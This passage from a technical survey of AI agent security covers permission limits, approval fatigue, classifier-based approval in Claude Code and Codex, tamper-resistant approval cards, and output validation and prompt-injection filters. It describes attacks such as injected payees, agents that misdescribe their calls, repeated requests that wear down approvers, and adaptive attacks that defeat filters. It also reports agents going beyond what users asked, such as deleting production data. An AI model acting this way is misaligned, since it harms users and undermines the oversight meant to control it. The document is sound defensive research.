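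Noyan measured the reduction in access by weighting each permission 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of this weight, and adding RoBERTa's predictions raised the figure to 84.4%. However, this measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, and the combined system denied at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. All the tasks were legitimate, so the test did not measure how many attacks the system would stop. Like a list of tool names, these permissions also do not restrict who the recipient can be.

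Noyan also tried fixed bans on risky combinations, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. The bans changed nothing when RoBERTa's predictions were in place. When Noyan applied them to each department's full set of permissions, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk weight in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The data analysts lost the most, 28 of 90 tasks. Those tasks needed web requests but no uploaded files. The ban still removed web access because the department had permission for both. Noyan proposes applying such bans only when a task tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this. Of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, 56 never needed both.

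Stronger models make similar mistakes. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, cites a study in which frontier models omitted permissions that coding tasks needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making a model more cautious would reduce the excess permissions but probably lead it to omit more of the necessary ones.

### Showing the agent what its permissions cost

Agents may also use more privilege than they need when they have a choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper proposes putting a price on each permission and showing it to the agent while it plans.

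The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each additional permission expires after a fixed time. While the agent holds it, it uses up a budget that slowly refills. The cost per minute is:

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum covers every extra permission the agent holds. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. With one of these three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses to grant the third.

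Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, and now has to fix a public program. Permission to read the code counts as 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to read and write counts as 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because writing to a public program can also send data out. In the paper's example, the agent reads first, requests write access only when it needs it, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This totals 93 units, compared with 240 for requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes.

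The limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the program that issues credentials withdraws a permission when its time is up and all the extra ones when the budget runs out. This limits how much extra access the agent can hold and for how long, but a leak may take only seconds. The program also can't count credentials it did not issue, so the token that Cursor found in an unrelated file at PocketOS would not have used any of the budget.

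Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal with real agents, and the example comes from a simulation with made-up settings. An agent might ignore the prices, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. They suggest testing visible prices with and without an enforced budget, to see whether the information alone changes what agents choose.

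## Approval by people and by models

When fixed rules don't determine whether a tool call is allowed, a monitor like Agentao's prompts the user for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems did this in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now also let a second language model decide instead of the user.

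### How one approval becomes standing permission

Coding agents offer up to three levels of approval:

| Answer | What it permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | The call in the prompt | One use |
| Allow for the session | Similar calls, such as further file edits | Until the session ends |
| Always allow | Every call that matches a saved rule | Until someone deletes the rule |

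When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs permission to run a project's tests with the command npm test, the user can allow it once or choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second option saves a rule that allows every command beginning with npm test in all future sessions in the same repository. Approval for file edits lasts only for the session. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

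"Allow once" grants permission for a single use. The other two answers don't limit the number of uses, so if a user saved an "always allow" rule for send_money while paying an electricity bill, the rule would cover later payments too.

The user may also permit more than the prompt makes clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a Python setup script. Approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

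These permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow a permission after it was granted. Claude Code's current documentation describes a dialog for deleting saved rules, but the user has to remember to use it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how common standing permission has become. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

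### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since most commands are probably safe, and a user may reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

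Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

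In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because a user who has approved 20 similar requests may be tired.

Records of behaviour show a similar decline in code review, where people judge an agent's finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code changes. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories over the same period. Growing trust in agents could explain some of the rise, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers also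 looked less closely.

### A model in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each call. It became the default on three subscription plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which Claude Code decides whether to allow an action. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, though auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. It then allows most reads and most edits inside the project directory, and sends everything else to the classifier.

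The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to block uncertain calls. If it blocks a call, the second stage reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. When Anthropic ran an early version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It does not receive tool results either, because an attacker may have written them. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them. When Anthropic tested other combinations, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. A version that received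 only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

A classifier that doesn't receive tool results can't trace a value to its source. For the electricity bill, it would receive the user's request and the proposed payment but not the bill, so it could not check the account number against it. Claude Code has a similar problem when the agent tries to delete a directory whose name came from an earlier command's output. The classifier blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the directory.

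Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, for example, the classifier blocks matching calls. Claude Code does not save the instruction as a rule, so the limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, while a deny rule in the settings remains in force.

After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run there is nobody to prompt, so the agent carries on without the blocked call. Claude Code also refuses a call if the classifier returns no usable answer.

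Codex uses a separate reviewer in a similar way, but mainly for calls that would leave its sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes only the reviewer, so the same calls still need approval.

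### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic compared the classifier with people in a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

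The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

Asking both the testers and the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have run. The testers' block rate also fell as they answered more prompts, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

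The testers were probably less careful than they would be in real work, because they used an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not destroy their own files or their employer's data. They were also less likely than a project's own developer to know which commands were unusual. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product it tested. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often people and the classifier refuse harmless ones. The study is stronger evidence that attention falls with repetition than that developers miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

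Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are probably much lower, since these figures cover only flagged ones. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

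### What the classifier misses

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic had seen some of the successful attacks and strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure covers both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

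The early version did worse on actions that agents had really attempted, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

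Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to relying on models for approval. A request often leaves out what the user would accept, and a better model can't supply information that nobody gave it. Withholding tool results from the classifier makes it harder for an injection to fool both the agent and the classifier, but it doesn't tell the classifier what the user would accept. Anthropic still recommends that users review serious changes to production systems themselves.

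The company Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 attack attempts succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the classifier is effective, because the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. Even with all the permission checks bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

### Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions

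If fatigue were the only problem, people would decide better when they saw fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested something close to this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

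One group of participants approved every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. Participants in the third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
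|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model review first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules reduced both the number of prompts and the level of protection. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically, and participants had approved the rest.

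Handing difficult decisions back to the user has a weakness. In the model-review group, the model correctly identified all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although they had not asked for the call. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, and people in that group answered prompts only for actions their own rules marked "ask". Still, participants who were asked to approve every action blocked far more than the testers in Anthropic's study. These participants had fewer decisions to make, and each prompt described the action's effect in plain language instead of showing a technical command.

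### Why the approver has to see the real call

An attentive approver can still make the wrong decision if the agent writes the description of the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address and leaves that copy out of an otherwise accurate description. The approver sees nothing wrong and has no reason to refuse.

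The Agent Step-Up (ASU) system creates the approval card from the call itself. A gateway that the agent can't control puts the call into canonical form and lists the tool, every recipient and every argument. It marks invisible characters and shows the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled untrusted. The user's phone signs a hash of the call, as in SUDP, and the gateway runs the stored call rather than anything the agent sends later.

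The researchers showed 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests to 15 language models from nine vendors, first with only the agent's description and then with the card. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the description and 98% when given the card. In the email example, all 15 models approved the description and refused the card.

The harmless requests were near misses that resembled attacks. The models refused none of them when they had only the description, but 16% when they had the card. Most of the refusals were due to placeholder text in the test materials, where a real message would have had a report. Without the refusals that cited the placeholder, the rate was about 2%. A card that reveals more also gives the approver more to object to, so message text has to appear in the form a user would expect.

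An incomplete card lets more attacks through. In a separate test with a simulated approver, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card listed only the payee and the amount, and 6% when it listed everything. The shorter card left out details such as an email's text or an extra recipient.

The approver also has to rely on the card rather than the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 AgentDojo attacks in which the agent lied about what it was doing. When a simulated approver compared the card with the task, 3% of the attacks succeeded. When the approver believed the agent's text, 54% succeeded, as many as with no trusted card. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%. For the 15 language models, however, the explanation made almost no difference once they had the card.

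No people took part in these tests. The simulated approvers overlooked details at rates the researchers chose, and the tests with language models can only show how automated reviewers behave. The results support showing approvers the real call, but they can't show how often a person would read it.

### Repeated requests and a second device

A compromised agent can keep sending requests until the approver makes a mistake. Without limits, this attack succeeded every time against a simulated approver. ASU allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, because the approver can make a mistake on any of the remaining requests.

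A broader approval makes a mistake more harmful. ASU offers an "allow similar" option that fixes the recipient and caps the amount and the number of uses. In one test, an attacker tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. With the option, attack success fell from 20% to zero for a simulated approver who usually noticed differences. But it rose from 30% to 70% for one who often approved without reading, because a single careless click also covered later calls.

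Approving on a separate phone gave no measurable advantage over approving on a trusted card on the computer where the agent runs. The two had the same results in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 comparisons in the other scenarios. The three differences came from the "allow similar" option, which only the phone version offered. However, none of the attacks took over the computer's display, the main danger a separate phone protects against. The phone's signature also lets someone else verify later which call the user's device approved.

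### Approval in ten agent runtimes

Developers often get their approval step from a runtime, the software library that runs the agent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, nine by running tests and the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its released code. One of the ten, smolagents, had no built-in approval step. The audit did not cover proprietary products such as Claude Code and Codex.

The researchers could test repeated requests in seven runtimes, and none of them limited these requests within a run. In five of the seven, the model could create 20 pending approvals in a single turn. The researchers could also test eight approval mechanisms to see whether an approval was tied to its exact call. In four of these, the call could change after approval.

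Most runtimes let the developer decide how to display approval requests, and only OpenClaw supplied a card that marks invisible characters and limits text length. The Model Context Protocol's software has a form for asking the user a question, and it passes on whatever text the tool server writes. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The protocol's specification already tells developers to use a different method for sensitive requests.

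No runtime produced a signed record that would let an outsider check what the user had approved. These findings cover the runtimes' defaults, and a developer can close several of the gaps by displaying the full arguments, giving each approval a nonce and an expiry, and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run.

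## Validating the proposed call and the tool's result

A call that the rules or an approver allow may still be malformed or wrong for the task, and a tool may return an error or an incomplete list. Output validation is therefore useful even when no one is attacking the agent.

### Five layers of checks on one payment

Suppose a planted line in the $100 electricity bill gives a thief's account as the payee's new one, and the model proposes send_money with that account and the amount 100. A validator can put the call through five layers of checks:

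| Layer | What it catches | The payment to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A call that breaks off halfway | Passes, because the call parses |
| Names | An invented tool or an extra argument | Passes, because send_money takes these two arguments |
| Types and ranges | A negative amount or an account number with a missing digit | Passes, because the account is real and $100 is a normal amount |
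| Grounding | A recipient that the model made up | Passes, because the number appears in the bill |
| Preconditions | A payment for a bill that the agent has not read or that the user has already paid | Passes, because the agent has read the bill and nobody has paid it |

Ordinary code can check a proposed call's syntax, names, types and ranges using only the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. The code can't tell from the schema who owns an account. Many account numbers include check digits to catch typing errors, but a thief's account number also passes that check if it is genuine.

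Grounding compares the call's arguments with the conversation. It can stop this payment only if it considers where in the conversation the number came from, as PACT and ToolFence do. Wrong values can also come from the agent's own earlier steps. *Agent Seer* (2026) cites a test called FuncBenchGen, in which models made syntactically valid calls but passed outdated or incorrect values from one call to the next.

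AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends checks at several points. The model's own software enforces the schema first, and code in front of the tool checks it again. A gateway applies business rules, such as a maximum payment, so staff can change these rules without touching the tool. Another check compares arguments with each other, for example to confirm that a start date comes before an end date. AWS also suggests an alarm for a sudden rise in failed checks, which may come from an attack or a wrong setting.

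### A valid format is not a correct call

A language model writes a call one token at a time. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks any token that would break the schema. Where the schema requires an amount, for example, the model can only write a number.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much forcing a schema helps. Verma tested three small open models on questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's calls with the expected ones. Each model answered the questions once in its usual way and once with a forced schema.

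| Model | Valid format | Correct function and arguments | Made no call when none fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls without the schema, and adding it did not make their calls more accurate. For Qwen, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Verma suggests that the extra correct calls would have had the right content without the schema, but in a format the scoring program could not read. With the schema, every call was valid, but more than 40% were still wrong.

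Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the schema has the same limit for them. It controls the format of a recipient, but it can restrict which recipient the model picks only if the developer can list every permitted recipient in advance. The schema also does not determine whether a call is needed. When none of the available tools fitted the question, Mistral still made a call 54% of the time.

Constrained decoding can also make answers worse. On school mathematics problems, forcing the output into JSON, a common data format, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with merely asking for JSON. Llama showed no loss in the tool-call test, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model. Constrained decoding also slowed output by 5% to 27%.

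### SPARC's checks before a call

Catching a well-formed but wrong call takes some understanding of the task. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research toolkit whose SPARC component checks calls with both rules and language models. The rules reject unknown tools, missing or unexpected arguments, and wrong types. One or more language models then check whether the function suits the request, whether the conversation supports each value, and whether the agent has skipped a necessary earlier step. SPARC also converts dates, currencies and units into the form the tool expects.

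If SPARC rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and a suggested correction, and tries again. Wright and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The share of tasks completed in a single attempt rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the share completed in all four attempts rose from 26.0% to 30.0%, so SPARC improved consistency more than average success.

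These tests measured mistakes and not attacks, and SPARC's language models read the message history, including any prompt injection in it.

### Gecko's rehearsal

Some mistakes show up only when the calls run. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent try a task with simulated tools before it uses the real ones. Ordinary code checks each call against the tool's schema. A language model then looks for values with the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL.

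If the call passes, a language model writes a plausible tool response and updates a short description of the simulated world. At the end, another model compares that description with the user's request. The agent can retry up to three times. If an attempt succeeds, the agent receives the plan from that attempt as guidance and then does the task with real tools.

In a test of the argument checks, the rules caught every schema error. The language models caught 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning without rejecting any correct arguments. Rehearsal raised GPT-4o's overall score on version 3 of the Berkeley benchmark from 76.93% to 84.62%, and GPT-5.5's from 75.63% to 81.11%. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.5 improved less, from 85.5% to 87.9%.

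Most of the benefit came from the final judgment of the whole task. On one set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o scored 72.0% with the full system, 70.5% without the argument checks and 61.5% without the final judgment. The rehearsals add time. On simple single-call tasks, allowing three retries raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds.

The agent can still make a different call once it has the real tools, so Gecko is not a barrier. Its simulation also lacks any information missing from the tool's description, such as which seats an airline has left. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran read-only tools on the benchmark's actual data and simulated only the calls that change something. A simulated bank would probably confirm the payment to the thief, because the description of send_money doesn't identify the account's owner.

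### Commands with fixed slots

The design of a tool can rule out some harmful calls. A tool that runs any database command lets the model write the whole command. A tool called cancel_booking(id) can instead run a command that a developer wrote, with a slot for the booking number. Parameterised commands like this are the standard defence against SQL injection. The database treats the slot's contents only as data, so they cannot turn a cancellation into a deletion of the whole table.

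The slot can still hold someone else's booking number, and the method protects only the program that receives the call. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested a similar separation for the model's own input by presenting untrusted text to it as a tool result. The paper concludes that developers can't yet rely on this, although better training might change that.

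### Trying out a change before keeping it

A coding agent often needs commands that no developer could write in advance. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before asking for approval. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, runs the command there and records what it does, but withholds the output from the agent. If the approver agrees, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

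Restoring a snapshot cannot bring back data that has left the container, so Caper switches off outside network access during the trial. It still records each attempted connection, including the destination and the files the program had read beforehand. The approver can then see that a script tried to send out a password file, although nothing was sent.

Staging covers longer stretches of work. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* keeps the agent's edits and deletions separate from the original files, but shows the agent the files as if the changes had been made. The user later commits the changes, discards them or postpones the decision, and the agent can't commit them itself.

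If a change has to take effect immediately, the tool can first save the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts. In a tool that deletes a database, "prepare" copies the database's structure and contents, "exec" deletes it, and "reverse" can restore it from the copy. A deletion tool built this way would have left PocketOS with a copy only seconds old.

### Actions that nobody can take back

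*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. By that definition, sending an email, posting publicly and deleting a file on someone else's server are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds a middle category for actions that a later action can partly make up for, such as buying a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee. The idea comes from sagas, a 1987 method for handling long database transactions in which each step has another step that compensates for it.

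The two papers classify email differently, since *Revisable by Design* counts a follow-up correction as compensation. Which view fits depends on the mistake. A follow-up email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger.

These methods do almost nothing to stop the payment to the thief. A fixed slot stops the account number from changing the command, but the number is still the thief's. A trial run would only show $100 going to that account. *CoAgent* treats payments and external email as impossible to undo, so the checks on these calls have to catch any problem before execution.

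Developers need to know which tools are irreversible, but the tools' own labels are a poor guide. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated the reversibility of 536 tools on a five-level scale that also takes the arguments into account. Their ratings differed from the tools' labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The ratings are uncertain too, since an AI-assisted reviewer's ratings matched theirs in only 75 of 148 cases.

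The scale still helped in a test on recorded agent runs. A guard based on it paused the harmful action for approval in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. A simpler guard that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18 of them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the finer scale added nine approval requests.

### Limits on what a tool returns

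After a call, the harness can check the result before the model reads it. The simplest checks cover its size and structure. AWS recommends a size limit for each tool, with a log entry whenever the limit cuts something off. Otherwise the agent may treat part of a list as the whole. If a list of transactions stops after 100 entries, the missing part may contain the payment for the bill the agent is handling.

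*SPA* (2026) also compares each result with a declared structure, so that a tool under an attacker's control cannot return a result in an unexpected form. This check misses failures that have the expected form. For example, a service may report success while its reply reads "Service under maintenance", and an agent may take that as the answer. Wright and colleagues use a language model to look for such silent errors. In tests on database queries, this nearly doubled one measure of how often agents fully or partly accomplished the query.

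Results may also contain secrets that the task doesn't need. AWS advises replacing detailed error messages, which can reveal how a system is built, with the general type of failure. Passwords and keys should also be replaced, because models don't reliably protect secrets they have read. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that kept revising its attacks, of which there were more than 20,000. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's replies before the user received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

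Removing the secret from the tool's result is safer still, since a model cannot reveal a password it never received. But either filter has to detect the secret, which is easy for a known password and much harder for a private fact that someone can phrase in many ways.

### Reducing a result to typed fields

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls, because a prompt injection is made of words. A separate, quarantined model reads the text and can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. It may send more than one value at a time, but only a few, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

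For their shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on its relevance. The agent receives the median scores instead of the reviews. Their scheduling agent receives a list of time slots instead of an email, and their bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines.

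| Agent | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a number can't contain an instruction. But the design loses any useful information that doesn't fit into the fields. A time slot leaves out almost nothing useful, while a list of line numbers often leaves out a bug report's explanation of the problem. A developer also has to design the fields for each task, and the bug-fixing version took considerable trial and error.

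In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) use a looser method that needs no fields designed in advance. Before each call, the model specifies the data the call should return, including their format and limits. A language model then extracts only those data from the result. If the task needs a longer text, such as an email to summarize, a second module gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module removes the passage that triggered the attempt.

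With both modules, the strongest attack on AgentDojo succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases on three open models, compared with 22–30% without them. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 13 to 38 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, the best of the three without a defence, lost the most, partly because the second module often mistook ordinary data for an instruction and removed it.

### A well-formed value can be false

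Reducing the electricity bill to typed fields leaves only an account number and an amount. This removes the sentence announcing a new account, but if the quarantined model took the account number from that sentence, the number is the thief's. Yu, Cheng and Liu describe the same problem with a payment to a "Doctor John", whose contact entry contains an attacker's email address. Their defence lets the payment through because the address has the right format and the agent calls only the expected tool.

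Jacob and colleagues likewise say that their method does not stop an attacker from supplying false information. An attacker who cannot give the shopping agent an instruction can still write a glowing review. The median limits the effect of one such review but not of a hundred.

Data that have passed through a quarantined model therefore remain untrusted, and *SPA* explicitly does not count the model as a way to clean them. *SPILLWAY* (2026) trusts some fields more than others. If the user has not named a recipient, it normally accepts one only if a trusted tool returned the value in an identity field and the same value does not also appear in free text. This check fails if the tool's provider puts an attacker's value in the identity field, which *SPILLWAY* excludes from its threat model. Detecting a false account number requires a second source that the attacker does not control, such as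 last year's bills or the user.

### Filters for injected instructions

Many tasks need the text itself, so a developer may add a filter that scans each result for injected instructions. These filters are usually small language models trained for this purpose. They are easy to add because the agent does not have to change.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 filters on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any attack to get results known to be harmless. The table shows six of the filters. The columns on harmless material use each filter's normal setting. The columns on injections use a setting that produces false alarms on 1% of harmless results, to make the comparison fair.

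| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
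| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A task counts as blocked if the filter flags any of its tool results. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 results each, so a moderate false-alarm rate blocks most of them. Across all 15 filters, the false-alarm rate on tool results ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard, for example, wrongly flagged the message "Password updated."

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. If one result in 1,000 contains an injection, then 100,000 results contain 100 injections. A filter with Horizon-Labs' detection rate would catch 82 of them and raise 999 false alarms, about 12 for every injection caught.

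Published scores are a poor way to choose a filter. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks that Liu used in the test. Training on an attack's text did not help PIGuard detect that text in a new context. When attacks were placed inside τ-bench results, it caught 52.1% of those whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, which Liu attributes to training examples that looked like tool results. False alarms were more predictable than detection, so developers can learn a good deal about them by running a filter on their own agent's harmless results.

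All these attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. Attackers who adapt to a published filter succeed much more often than fixed tests indicate. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks beat most of 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time.

A filter can therefore reduce the number of injections that reach the model but can't be the only protection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also argues that scanning content is no substitute for limiting what a tool can do.

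### When to fail closed

A system fails closed if it refuses a call when a check can't be completed, for example because the validator has crashed or timed out. Whether it should fail closed on a proposed call depends on whether someone can undo the call. A payment, an external email or a deletion without an up-to-date backup should wait until the check works or the user decides. An edit to a staged file can go ahead, since the user will review it before it takes effect.

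A filter can check only part of a tool's result without giving an error message. Several filters in Liu's test, including PIGuard, scanned only the first 512 tokens of a text. If the harness then passes on the whole text, the model receives unscanned material. The harness should scan a long result in pieces or withhold the part that the filter did not scan.

Withholding a result does not undo the call that produced it. When PIGuard flags "Password updated.", the password has already changed. If the harness drops the message, the agent may request the action again because it received no confirmation. After a payment, the harness can replace the bank's text with its own fixed message that the payment went through.

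## When what runs differs from what was checked

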